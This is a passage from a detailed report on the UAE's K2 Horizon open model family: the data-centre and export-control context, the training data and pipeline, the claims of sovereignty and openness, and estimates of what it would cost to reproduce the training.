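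The UAE hopes to use the capacity at home and to sell it. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the full gigawatt of capacity, once completed, could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. Peng Xiao has presented AI services as a possible export. Neither aim requires an Emirati model, and the public plans do not reserve a share of Stargate UAE for IFM.

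### The war with Iran

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

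The Amazon sites are the only Emirati data centres that the Reuters report describes as damaged. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that state-backed companies took measures to protect workers on the Abu Dhabi campus at the height of the fighting and kept building.

The war has had a larger effect on the later phases. Four of Reuters' sources said the UAE would probably spread the 5 gigawatts over several sites around the country instead of putting them all on one 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were also considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Three sources said the new design included missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would affect costs or the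 timetable, so a delay to the later phases is plausible but unconfirmed.

Dispersal would make it harder for one attack to disable the system, but each site would need its own power supply, backup cooling and defences. Developers generally train a large model on chips that sit close together, because the chips constantly exchange results. Several medium-sized sites would therefore be better suited to the everyday use of models than to training very large ones.

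### K2 Horizon's own hardware

IFM trained K2 Horizon on a far smaller system than Stargate UAE. The K2 Team used servers that each hold eight H200 chips, two Intel processors and about 1.6 terabytes of ordinary memory. Each chip has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, so that servers can share the work of one training run. Other projects used the same machines, and scheduling software decided which jobs had priority. IFM also copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage in case the cluster's own storage failed.

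The servers have the same configuration as those in the cluster that trained K2-V2 in 2025. The hardware section of *K2-V2* gives the chip model, power rating and network, but not the cluster's location, owner or number of chips. The corresponding section of the K2 Horizon report omits the same three details. IFM may have used the same cluster or a different one with identical servers.

Other details in the K2-V2 report make it possible to estimate the number of chips. At each training step, the cluster processed 1,200 sequences of text. IFM divided the chips into groups of eight, and each group handled three sequences at a time:

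- 1,200 sequences ÷ 3 per group = 400 groups
- 400 groups × 8 chips = 3,200 chips

At 700 watts each, 3,200 H200s draw about 2.2 megawatts, or perhaps 4 megawatts including cooling and the rest of the servers. The higher figure would be about 2 percent of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

A cluster of this size would also have been enough to pre-train K2 Horizon. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. The six models would therefore require about 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, half of them for the dense 32B model and a quarter for the flagship. At 30 percent of their top speed, 3,200 H200s would finish in about three and a half months. The real project needed more computation, because this estimate leaves out later training stages, experiments and the work IFM lost when it went back to earlier checkpoints.

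The cluster's ownership and location matter for MBZUAI's claim to "fully sovereign" AI. K2-V2's developer publishes its training logs but has not named the country where it trained the model. If the cluster is in Abu Dhabi, somebody obtained an American licence for it, because K2-V2 came out seven months before BIS relaxed the rules. If it is in the United States, where IFM has a laboratory, the chips needed no export licence, but the training took place under American jurisdiction. A third country is also possible. The UAE relied on American hardware in each case, but the legal risks would differ.

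### What Washington could cut off, and what it could not

The US government has the most power over chips it has not yet let out of the country. It could let G42's and Core42's approvals lapse on 6 April 2027, refuse new licences or remove American companies from the list. It could also order American cloud companies to stop renting computing power to particular Emirati customers. Chips already in the UAE would keep working, but they would be harder to repair or replace and would gradually fall behind newer ones.

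A cut-off would probably hurt IFM's ambitious future models more than its current work. If IFM kept access to about 3,200 H200s, it could train another family like K2 Horizon without any of the hundreds of thousands of chips in the 2025 agreement, but it would need many more than 3,200 to match the largest American developers. Washington could stop even the smaller project if the cluster belongs to an American company or is in the United States. Outsiders cannot judge this risk without the missing details about the cluster.

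The US cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It could pressure Hugging Face, the American company that hosts K2 Horizon's files, but copies on other servers would remain and the Apache licence would still allow their use. BIS created an export control category for some AI model weights in January 2025, but the category never covered published weights, and BIS abolished it in November 2026. A Chinese company that cannot rent a thousand H200s in Abu Dhabi can therefore still download a model that IFM trained on such chips.

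An Emirati ministry could keep its copy too, but it would need hardware to run it. The controls on data centre chips cover the eight-chip server that the flagship needs, but not the laptops that can run the small K2 Horizon models. As a government agency, the ministry can now import such a server without a licence, and it would be sensible to do so while the rule is in force. After a break with Washington, it could run the flagship only for as long as that server lasted.

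## What the models were built from

K2 Horizon was trained on American chips, and American and Chinese models generated much of its training text. IFM chose the source material, wrote most of the software that turned it into training data, and trained all six models itself.

The table lists the main ingredients, using figures from the K2 Team. The totals for Nvidia and GPT-OSS-120B are sums of separate collections. Token counts show how much text IFM had available, but IFM may have used some of it more than once and some not at all.

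| Ingredient | Origin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, scientific papers, books | Public collections such as Common Crawl | About 6.8 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron data sets | Nvidia, United States | About 7.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, maths and instructions |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI, United States | Over 7 trillion tokens of synthetic text |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba, China | 800 billion tokens of maths solutions |
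| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba, China | Reasoning, answers and coding sessions for mid-training |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Tasks and demonstrations, mainly for fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek, China | Tasks and demonstrations, mainly for fine-tuning |
| Arabic text | The Jais project and public collections | About 512 billion tokens |
| Dimensions of the 3.7B, 7B and 32B models | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Number of layers, width, attention layout |
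| Expert layers of the 36B and 375B models | DeepSeek's DeepSeekMoE | Many small experts plus a shared one |
| Tokenizer, data pipelines, main training code | IFM | Used throughout the project |

About three quarters of the web text that IFM kept from Nvidia's Nemotron data sets is synthetic. Models produced it by rewriting web pages, translating them, or writing questions and answers based on them.

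IFM copied Qwen3's dimensions, which saved it some expensive experiments, but it trained the weights from scratch, so none of Qwen3's knowledge carried over. IFM also started from DeepSeek's choices for how much text the flagship should process at each training step, then halved the amount after small trials mostly favoured the lower figure.

### From raw text to the finished flagship

Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge. IFM trained the flagship on 7.05 trillion tokens, changed the mix of text, and continued for another 8.05 trillion. The run had started before all the data was ready. The second mix had more web pages and more worked solutions to programming tasks, but less plain source code.

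IFM used a forecast to help choose its data mix. It trained small models on each of three candidate mixes. At 1.5 billion parameters, a mix with many instruction-style examples had the best average score on 13 tests, 40.5, while a mix with more web text scored 36.6. But the trends in the small models suggested that the order would reverse in larger ones. At 31 billion parameters, IFM predicted 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. It based its final mixes on the web-heavy candidate and did not train the alternatives at full size, so the prediction remains untested.

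The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models share a collection of 22 trillion tokens, so each processed more text in pre-training than the flagship did. The 3.7B and 36B models received the same text at every step, and so did the 7B and 32B models. Researchers can therefore compare the models in each pair without worrying about differences in the data. The 0.9B model was trained on only about 5 trillion tokens.

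In mid-training, IFM gave the flagship progressively longer texts, using about 1.1 trillion tokens at a context length of 32K, 0.5 trillion at 128K and 0.3 trillion at 512K. At this stage, IFM also introduced agentic tasks, which involve tools such as a terminal or browser.

Detailed records of people working through such tasks are rare, so IFM made its own. It took about 21 million code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and had Qwen3.5-397B write what the developer might have been thinking before each change. IFM's software then inserted these thoughts between the real pieces of code. After filtering, IFM had 181 billion tokens of text that read like a programmer's working session.

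In the next stage, reinforcement learning, IFM trained five specialist versions of the flagship, one each for web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. Training in following instructions included learning when to say "I don't know".

The training compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose two of four attempts succeed and score 1, and the other two fail and score 0. The software subtracts the average score, 0.5, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, also 0.5, which gives the successful attempts +1 and the failures −1. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, there is nothing to compare, so IFM discards them. In practice, IFM used between 8 and 128 attempts per task.

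Some of the progress was in basic skills, such as calling tools correctly. At first, 32 percent of the office-work specialist's attempts included a tool call that the software could not read or that named a nonexistent tool. That share fell to 0.1 percent, mostly within the first 30 training steps.

IFM then combined the five specialists into one model in a few minutes. For most of the weights, it used RAM, which averages a change only over the specialists that made it. If the search specialist alone had raised a weight by 0.0004, the merged model kept the full increase, whereas an average over all five would have reduced it to 0.00008. For attention and the blocks that process every token, IFM used another method, ISO-merger, which accounts for several specialists changing the same weights in similar ways.

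The merged model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, compared with 62.5 for the search specialist. On a simulated banking service it scored 19.5, below the tool-use specialist's 24.0 but well above the 11.0 recorded before reinforcement learning.

Finally, IFM fine-tuned the merged model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, most of them from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The flagship's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, give some idea of how much this stage mattered:

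- 37.8 percent after mid-training
- 46.1 percent after reinforcement learning and merging
- 70.2 percent after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning brought the largest gain, but part of it came from learning the test's format. The demonstrations included sessions in the same terminal program, which the model had not encountered before. After fine-tuning, the program rejected 0.11 replies per attempt as unreadable, down from 3.26.

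The smaller models skipped some training stages. The 32B and 36B models went straight from mid-training to fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. The 0.9B model had reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning on demonstrations. Instead, IFM refined it using several specialist models as teachers.

### How a maths problem became training text

This invented problem shows how IFM produced its synthetic maths text: "A baker packs 150 rolls into bags of 12. How many rolls are left over?"

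1. Qwen3-32B writes out its reasoning and an answer. It might divide 150 by 12, find that there are 12 full bags, calculate 12 × 12 = 144 and subtract to get 6.
2. IFM's software removes the formatting tokens of Qwen3's chat program and joins the problem, the reasoning and the answer. This is already a complete training document. If the solution had been unfinished after 15,500 tokens, IFM would have thrown it away.
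3. GPT-OSS-120B receives the same solution with a request to turn it into study material. It might write a short lesson on remainders that uses the rolls as an example.
4. In a separate rewrite, GPT-OSS-120B turns the solution into a conversation, such as a debate, an interview or a discussion between two students.
5. All three documents become part of K2 Horizon's pre-training text.

Qwen3's solutions to IFM's 250 million problems came to 800 billion tokens. The rewrites contain more than twice as much text, with 566 billion tokens of study guides and 1.5 trillion of conversations. GPT-OSS-120B's solutions added another 424 billion tokens.

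Computer programs had generated over 80 percent of the problems from templates, so the problems were less varied than one would expect from their number. About 4 percent involved determining whether a large number was prime or finding its prime factors. These problems accounted for 59 percent of the Qwen3 solutions that ran out of space.

IFM had no comparable collection of programming problems, and a model repeatedly asked for new ones tends to write similar ones. IFM therefore gave GPT-OSS-120B random combinations of an algorithm, a piece of real code and settings such as difficulty and style. This produced 259 million tasks. Even so, 73 percent of them ended with "Good luck!", and IFM removed the phrase.

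The largest synthetic collection, at about 3.2 trillion tokens, was generated from questions. For each question, IFM's search engine found eight relevant documents among 994 million, and GPT-OSS-120B used them to write something like a lesson plan, a legal memo or an argument from first principles. IFM checked the results for repetition by running them through a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more. IFM's reasoning texts shrank about as much as natural web text and code, which is good evidence that their wording varied but doesn't show that their contents were correct.

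### Why IFM left most of it unchecked

IFM did not compare the maths solutions with known answers or run the programs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote. The K2 Team argue that a document with one wrong token is still mostly useful, and point out that strict filtering would make the text less varied. It would probably remove the hardest problems most often. IFM did remove documents with faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless repetition.

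Other research gives some support to training on flawed solutions. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training a model on a stronger model's solutions with wrong final answers could improve its reasoning more than training it on correct solutions written by people. A likely reason is that another model's text is closer to what the model being trained would produce. But the comparison was with human writing, so it does not show that a model's wrong solutions are as useful as its correct ones.

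In a more direct comparison, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that models trained on correct solutions solved 3 percentage points more tasks at the first attempt than models trained on incorrect solutions to the same problems. It also cites earlier work in which filtering solutions with model-written tests brought no improvement. Both findings can be true if a filter removes useful problems along with the errors, because that loss may offset the gain from more correct text.

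Filters for maths have similar weaknesses. A simple checker may reject a correct answer because it is in a different form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) discusses this type of failure. A checker that looks only at the final number will also accept correct answers that follow from faulty reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), these made up 31.6 percent of a model's correct answers to problems with 23 operations.

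Reinforcement learning may also repair some of the damage. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy after training on faulty solutions and its accuracy after later reinforcement learning. The experiment used one model of about a billion parameters and one set of school maths problems, so the finding may not apply to a model as large as the flagship. K2 Horizon's 32B and 36B models had no reinforcement learning, so they could not have benefited from any such repair.

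The weakest part of IFM's argument is the assumption that mistakes are random. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but a teacher model may make the same mistake on every problem of a certain kind. The rewrites could then copy that mistake into several more documents.

IFM had trouble with flaws repeated across its own training data. In an early set of coding demonstrations, the project was always in a folder called /workspace. The model learned to look there even when the files were somewhere else, and its success rate on tasks that did not name the folder fell by 40 percent. Early mid-training data also contained badly described tools, and the resulting model often made up tool calls. IFM then varied the folders and wrote much stricter format checks.

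IFM did check correctness where doing so was easy or especially important. Programs verified 8.6 million answers to instructions such as "use exactly three paragraphs". Reinforcement learning required a score for every attempt. In the last 50 billion tokens of the flagship's fine-tuning, IFM used only successful demonstrations. IFM therefore favoured variety early and correctness late, which is reasonable. But the K2 Team do not compare a model trained on checked pre-training text with one trained on unchecked text, so they have not shown that leaving out the checks made K2 Horizon better.

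### The Arabic text and IFM's own work

The Arabic text is the most distinctively Emirati ingredient. The Jais project did most of the collecting, and its corpus contains 902 million documents from websites, books, news and Wikipedia. IFM added public web data, along with questions and answers that Nvidia had translated from English. Altogether, IFM had about 512 billion Arabic tokens available. Among languages other than English, only French had more, with 753 billion.

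Arabic is still a small part of the models' training data. Text in languages other than English made up roughly 7 percent of the pre-training mix. If IFM used those languages in proportion to the text available in each, about 2 percent of the mix was Arabic.

Arabic plays a much larger role in the tokenizer. IFM trained it on 25.2 gigabytes of text, of which 5.9 gigabytes, nearly a quarter, was Arabic. A tokenizer of this kind starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins pairs that often occur together. The Arabic word for "book", كتاب, has four letters, stored as eight bytes. A tokenizer trained on little Arabic may leave the word in several pieces, while one trained on more can learn it as a single token. Fewer tokens make the model cheaper to run and let it take in longer Arabic documents. Its knowledge of Arabic law or literature still has to come from the training text.

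IFM's other main contribution is the system that made the models. Its engineers wrote the search engine, the software for generating tasks, and xLLM, the program that ran pre-training and mid-training. They also developed mixture-of-value attention. For reinforcement learning, they combined their own work with open-source programs, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM. IFM's laboratories in California and Paris may have done some of this work, but an Emirati institution directs the project and keeps the results.

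This expertise is probably more useful to the UAE than any single data set, because the team can replace Qwen3 with another teacher model and run the pipelines again.

### How well "sovereign" fits

When MBZUAI called K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign" in January 2026, it also advertised a "Truly Independent Data Pipeline" because IFM had curated all the training data sets. However, other developers' models had written some of the text. K2 Think V2 was based on K2-V2, whose training text included about 950 billion words of questions and answers written by Mistral-7B, a French model, according to *K2-V2*. GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers in the fine-tuning data that IFM released with K2-V2.

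K2 Horizon relies on other models much more than K2-V2, which was trained mostly on human-written text. If "sovereign" means independent of foreign AI, K2 Horizon is less sovereign than K2 Think V2.

This can reasonably be called dependence. The K2 Team say that a strong teacher is essential and that using the newly released Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved their model. IFM also cannot fully inspect what it inherits, because the teachers' developers have not published all their training data. Many of the teachers called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. They may have learned this from web pages or from training on those models' outputs, a practice at the centre of a dispute between Washington and Chinese developers.

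Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also often referred to a "desired oververbosity" setting that was not in the conversation. In one sample of IFM's synthetic data, 9.2 percent of examples had this fault. IFM now rejects such examples, but it can only filter habits that someone has noticed. A teacher model's political bias or a gap in its knowledge would be much harder to detect than a strange phrase.

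The other reading is that IFM made sensible use of free models that nobody can take back. It ran Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, on its own chips, so Moonshot could not have switched that copy off, and no foreign company can erase the text IFM has already generated. IFM also used teacher models from both the United States and China, which makes it less dependent on either country.

Even companies with far more money than IFM commonly use other developers' models to generate training text. Nvidia's public data sets included text generated by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama. IFM removed that text before training, probably out of legal caution, because Alibaba and Meta released those models under their own licences. Whether IFM's use of its other teacher models was lawful also depends on their licences, since the right to download a model does not always include the right to train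 another one on its outputs.

Some of the services IFM used would have been easier to withdraw than the models. The simulated computers for reinforcement learning ran in Amazon's cloud, and the search specialist relied partly on a commercial web search service. IFM could have replaced these, but suddenly losing access would have interrupted the work.

The UAE can run and modify the finished weights without asking Alibaba or OpenAI, so it is fair to call its control over them "sovereign". But "fully sovereign" and "truly independent" overstate how independently IFM made its models.

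The difference would matter more if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best weights. IFM could keep using Kimi K3 or use K2 Horizon as a teacher. It also has ways to get more out of an existing teacher, such as having a second model use the correct solution to write hints that don't reveal it. When IFM reran failed tasks with these hints, the share of tasks with at least one successful demonstration rose from 54 to 73 percent, though some of the failed tasks would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Even with these methods, IFM would find it harder to keep up with developers that had newer and stronger teachers.

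## What was published, and whether it can be reproduced

IFM relied on other developers' models to make K2 Horizon, and anyone checking or repeating its work needs the materials IFM has published. On 3 September, people could download the flagship's weights, but not its intermediate checkpoints or training code. By November, IFM had released most of what it had promised. Another laboratory with enough chips could now train a model much like the flagship, but not an exact copy, because some of the training text is still missing.

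### What IFM promised and what it delivered

MBZUAI announced on 3 September that every model came with "weights, code, training data, and methodology". Hector Liu, who directs IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory, said developers could "verify every claim we make along the way". IFM was more cautious in its own launch post. According to Cornelißen, it promised training data "or" data recipes, and a recipe only describes how to make similar data.

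IFM's model cards, the descriptions that accompany the files, differed on how much had been released. In *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, IFM described the intermediate checkpoints, training data and code as already public. For the flagship, IFM wrote that it had released only the final checkpoint and that the rest "will be released". The same sentence appears in *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B*, a copy of the 36B model's card published by the software company Interfaze. The 32B model was unfinished; in *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, IFM labelled it "Stage1" and promised a final checkpoint later.

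The cards linked to two data sets on Hugging Face, K2-Horizon-Pretrain-Data and K2-Horizon-Midtrain-Data. Cornelißen tried both links on 4 September and got error 401, which means the visitor lacks permission. Neither data set was among the 17 that IFM listed publicly. Hugging Face gives the same error for a private data set and for one that doesn't exist, so the test could not show whether the two data sets existed.

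Yet other users soon found several terabytes of K2 Horizon's training data on the same site, including about 4.5 TB of maths and 3.3 TB of code. Both observations can be correct, because IFM had divided its pre-training data into five collections with different names, such as Math-Reasoning and Code-Reasoning, and the links that Cornelißen tried did not lead to them. IFM may also have published some pages before uploading their files. At one point the page for *SFT-Reasoning*, the smallest of the five collections, had a full description, but Hugging Face detected no data files.

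The table compares the state of the release in early September with the list in the K2 Team's technical report.

| Item | Early September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Available, except that the 32B model was unfinished | All six models |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Public for the 7B, according to its card; promised for the 36B and 375B | 380 |
| Pre-training data | Some collections online; the linked data set inaccessible | 21.6 TB, without third-party and multilingual text |
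| Mid- and post-training data | The linked data set inaccessible | Software for generating similar data |
| Code | Public for the 7B, according to its card; promised for the 36B and 375B | 17 repositories |
| Training logs | Promised | 58 training runs |

The totals in the K2 Team's list match its details. The five larger models have 68 to 70 checkpoints each and the 0.9B model has 36, for a total of 380. The largest data collection, at 8.37 TB, is Pretrain-Behaviors, the texts that GPT-OSS-120B wrote from search results. TxT360-v2, which contains web pages and questions about them, is another 5.29 TB. Downloading all five collections would take about two days on a fast office connection of one gigabit per second. The flagship's 68 checkpoints would take longer, since they total about 52 TB if each is as large as the final weights.

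The 32B model now has final weights and 69 checkpoints, and IFM is still adding to the release. On 6 December, Local Model Watch's *「K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-Uno-Plus」テキスト生成モデル* (2026) reported a new adapter for the flagship model. The adapter is a small add-on that speeds up text generation by proposing several tokens at a time. The November list had no such adapter for this model.

MBZUAI therefore described the release in the present tense in September, and IFM had largely completed it by November. The delay mattered to anyone who chose K2 Horizon at launch for its openness, but it was short.

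### What is still missing

#### Text from other collections

IFM trained on public data sets that it does not republish. They contain about 9.4 trillion tokens, of which 7.5 trillion are in Nvidia's Nemotron collections. The K2 Team name each data set and the parts they used, and Nvidia offers its collections for download. A group that wants to repeat the training can therefore get most of this text from the original publishers. It would have to accept their licences, and the publishers may have changed or withdrawn some files.

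RefineCode, the largest source of program code at about 1.8 trillion tokens, may be harder to obtain. The K2 Team's list of public data sets gives download locations for the Nemotron collections and for Stack-Edu, a smaller code collection, but only a reference to a research paper for RefineCode.

At least a fifth of the text used to train a typical K2 Horizon model is missing from IFM's 21.6 TB. Ordinary program code made up 13.4 percent of the mix IFM started from, and all of it came from other publishers. Text in languages other than English made up about 7 percent of the final mix. IFM republishes neither. The real share of missing text is higher, because Nvidia also supplied much of the web text.

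#### The Arabic text

The Arabic corpus is harder to replace than Nvidia's data. The K2 Team describe its contents only in general terms and do not explain why they withhold the multilingual text, though copyright in the books and news articles it includes is a likely reason. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the most distinctively Emirati part of K2 Horizon. A researcher investigating why the model gave a certain answer about Gulf history could search the English web pages but not the Arabic ones.

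#### Mid- and post-training data

In the later stages of training, IFM used 106 million documents and recorded work sessions, totaling 1.17 trillion tokens. It has not published this collection, but the K2 Team offers the software that produced it and says others can use that software to regenerate the data.

Another group that tried to regenerate the data would not get the same data. A language model picks its words partly at random, so Kimi K3 would write a different demonstration each time it received the same task. IFM's software also sent about 5 million requests to a commercial web search service, whose results change as websites do. The group would need to pay for the searches and have enough chips to run very large teacher models. About a quarter of the recorded sessions came from public collections, which are easier to find.

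IFM was more open with the mid- and post-training data for its previous model than with K2 Horizon's. The Hugging Face collection for *K2-V2* includes TxT360-Midas, which was the model's mid-training data according to IFM's *TxT360-MidAS*, and TxT360-3efforts, which contains about 9.5 million conversations for fine-tuning. MBZUAI described K2 Horizon as the "widest expression" of the family's transparency, which is fair for the number of models and checkpoints but not for mid- and post-training data.

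This matters because much of the flagship's skill at agentic tasks came from these stages, especially fine-tuning. An outsider who suspects that the demonstrations resembled a test too closely would find the best evidence in the demonstrations themselves.

#### Some of the history

IFM deleted most of the flagship's checkpoints during training. The 68 that remain are enough to follow the broad course of training, but not to determine exactly what changed inside the model during a sudden failure that lasted a few dozen steps.

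The list of published items also does not include the pre-training text in the order the models processed it. LLM360 published this for its 65-billion-parameter model in 2024. To look up which documents a model had just processed when its predictions went wrong, a researcher would have to rebuild the sequence from the separate collections, some of which IFM does not supply.

### Licences and definitions of open-source AI

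IFM releases the models, the code and four of the five data collections under Apache 2.0. Anyone who passes the material on must keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also lets users use any patents the contributors hold on the material. Cornelißen checked the cards of all six models and found the same licence on each, which is not always the case for models advertised as open.

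TxT360-v2 has a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), which also allows commercial use but requires users to credit the source. Neither licence can grant rights that IFM doesn't have. The people who wrote the web pages in TxT360-v2 still own their copyright, so a company that trains a model on the collection has to judge for itself whether that is legal.

A permissive licence is only one part of openness, and K2 Horizon rates differently under the two best-known standards for the other parts. The stricter standard comes from LLM360, which, as quoted by IFM, aims to release "all model checkpoints, code, and data". K2 Horizon meets this standard for training code, settings and logs, but the release includes only part of the pre-training data and some of the intermediate checkpoints.

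LLM360 is also not independent of IFM. Liu and Xing helped found it, and it has since moved its Hugging Face page to IFM's. IFM is therefore measuring itself against a standard that its own people wrote, and it still does not fully meet it.

The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, maintains the usual definition of open-source software. In October 2024 it published a definition for AI, which requires developers to release the model's weights and the code for preparing data, training the model and running it. They do not have to release all the training data, but they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. That includes explaining where any private data came from and listing the public and commercial sources.

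K2 Horizon probably meets this definition. IFM has released the weights and code under a suitable licence, and the K2 Team describe in unusual detail how they selected, filtered and mixed the text. The most obvious weakness is that they say little about the Arabic corpus. Some free-software advocates think the Open Source Initiative was too lenient, because people cannot fully study or rebuild a model without its data. Supporters of the definition reply that a stricter rule would exclude any model trained on medical records or other text that developers may not legally share.

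K2 Horizon is therefore not literally "fully open", but the description is reasonable in comparison with most other models, whose developers publish little beyond the weights.

### Is it the largest fully open release?

MBZUAI called K2 Horizon "the largest fully open model release in AI history", and Combs repeated a similar claim in a headline. Whether this is true depends on how one measures size and which other models count as fully open.

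| Model | Developer | Parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, United States | 550 billion | 55 billion | |
| K2 Horizon 375B | IFM, UAE | 375 billion | 23 billion | 15.1 trillion |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion |
| Olmo 3.1 | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), United States | 32 billion | 32 billion | about 6 trillion |

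Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is the main problem for the claim. IFM's own card for its flagship lists Nemotron 3 Ultra at 550 billion parameters, while all six K2 Horizon models together, including their vocabulary tables, have only 467 billion. When Nvidia introduced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it promised to release the weights, training software, recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. IFM takes much the same approach to data.

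MBZUAI could answer that Nvidia did not promise a long series of intermediate checkpoints, which LLM360's definition requires. Because of this difference, there was a good case in November that K2 Horizon was the largest model with a published training history. But the difference does not justify the claim MBZUAI made on 3 September, when IFM had not yet released the flagship's intermediate checkpoints either.

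Apertus and Olmo have far fewer parameters than the flagship. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and published its weights, training code, checkpoints and scripts for rebuilding the training data. Ai2 goes further by publishing Olmo's mid- and post-training data, which makes Olmo the better choice for someone who wants to study every stage of a model's training.

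The order changes if size is measured by the computing used for training, because a mixture of experts takes little computing to train for its number of parameters. Pre-training Apertus 70B took about three times as many calculations as pre-training the K2 Horizon flagship, and K2-V2, IFM's previous model, took more than twice as many as the flagship. The six K2 Horizon models together took slightly more calculations than the two Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters.

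### What it would cost to repeat the training

The usual rule of thumb for pre-training can serve to estimate the cost of each model:

**calculations = 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The 6 is roughly the number of calculations training takes per active parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

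The flagship has 23.59 billion active parameters, excluding its vocabulary tables, and IFM trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens. At six calculations per parameter per token, that comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁴ calculations. An H200 chip can do at most about 989 trillion calculations per second at the precision IFM used. Training runs spend part of their time moving data between chips, so 40 percent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. At this rate, one H200 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations per hour, and training the flagship would take about 1.5 million H200-hours.

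The same method gives these estimates for the whole family:

| Model | Tokens | Calculations | H200-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 5.0 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| 3.7B | 21.9 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 350,000 |
| 7B | 21.9 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 640,000 |
| 32B | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 million |
| 36B-A4B | 21.9 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ | 430,000 |
| 375B-A23B | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million |

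The dense 32B model is twice as expensive as the flagship because it has more active parameters and IFM trained it on more text.

If renting an H200 costs $3 an hour, pre-training would cost about $4.5 million for the flagship, $1.9 million for the 7B and $56,000 for the 0.9B. A cluster of 3,200 chips, the size IFM probably used for K2-V2, could pre-train the flagship in about 20 days. A university department with a single eight-chip server would need 21 years to pre-train the flagship, but a little over three months for the 0.9B.

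Counting the vocabulary tables as parameters, as vLLM's *K2 Horizon 375B* does, raises the flagship's estimate to about 1.7 million H200-hours. The true number is probably between the two estimates, since looking up a token in the first vocabulary table takes almost no calculation. The assumed speed matters more. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed instead of 40, every estimate would rise by a third.

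Pre-training is also only part of the cost:

- **Mid-training.** The flagship processed about an eighth as many tokens as in pre-training. Long texts need extra calculations that the formula leaves out.
- **Post-training.** IFM spent 13.3 days on this stage for the flagship and 14.1 days for the 7B, on an undisclosed number of chips.
- **Failures.** During the flagship's pre-training, IFM went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times and threw away the work done since then. At one difficult point, it restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going back further.
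- **Synthetic data.** Other groups can download most of the synthetic text for pre-training, but they would have to generate the missing mid- and post-training data themselves.
- **Preparation.** IFM trained 33 small models on each of three candidate data mixes before it chose one. It also needed storage, engineers and many other experiments.

A second attempt would avoid some of these costs, because IFM has already published the settings that worked. It would still not produce identical weights, because chips fail at different moments and small rounding differences add up over hundreds of thousands of steps. A successful reproduction would have similar prediction errors during training and similar test scores at the end.

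### What researchers can do without a full rerun

The easiest check is to rerun the tests. IFM has published Eval360, the program it used for its own evaluations, so outsiders can use the same questions and scoring rules. They need to choose the right version of the model, because IFM replaced some early checkpoints. For the 3.7B and 7B models, several reported scores come from later versions that IFM trained to stop repeating text. Each checkpoint has a label on Hugging Face, and IFM advises researchers to specify one.

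Outsiders can also look for test questions in the training data. The K2 Team searched for material from 208 tests and removed matches for the 18 whose results they report. They found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, not counting two data sets whose cleaning was still under way. About 85 percent of the matches came from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. The team searched for sequences of eight identical tokens, so they would have missed translated or reworded questions. Researchers can try a looser search, except on the Arabic text and the unpublished demonstrations from the later stages.

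Researchers can use the checkpoints to study how a model's abilities develop. Early in mid-training, for example, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro suddenly fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by about 15. Both had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. The model's ordinary prediction error barely changed, so a developer tracking only that error would have missed the drops. The K2 Team report the drops but don't explain them. Outsiders could look for a cause by comparing the model's weights before and after.

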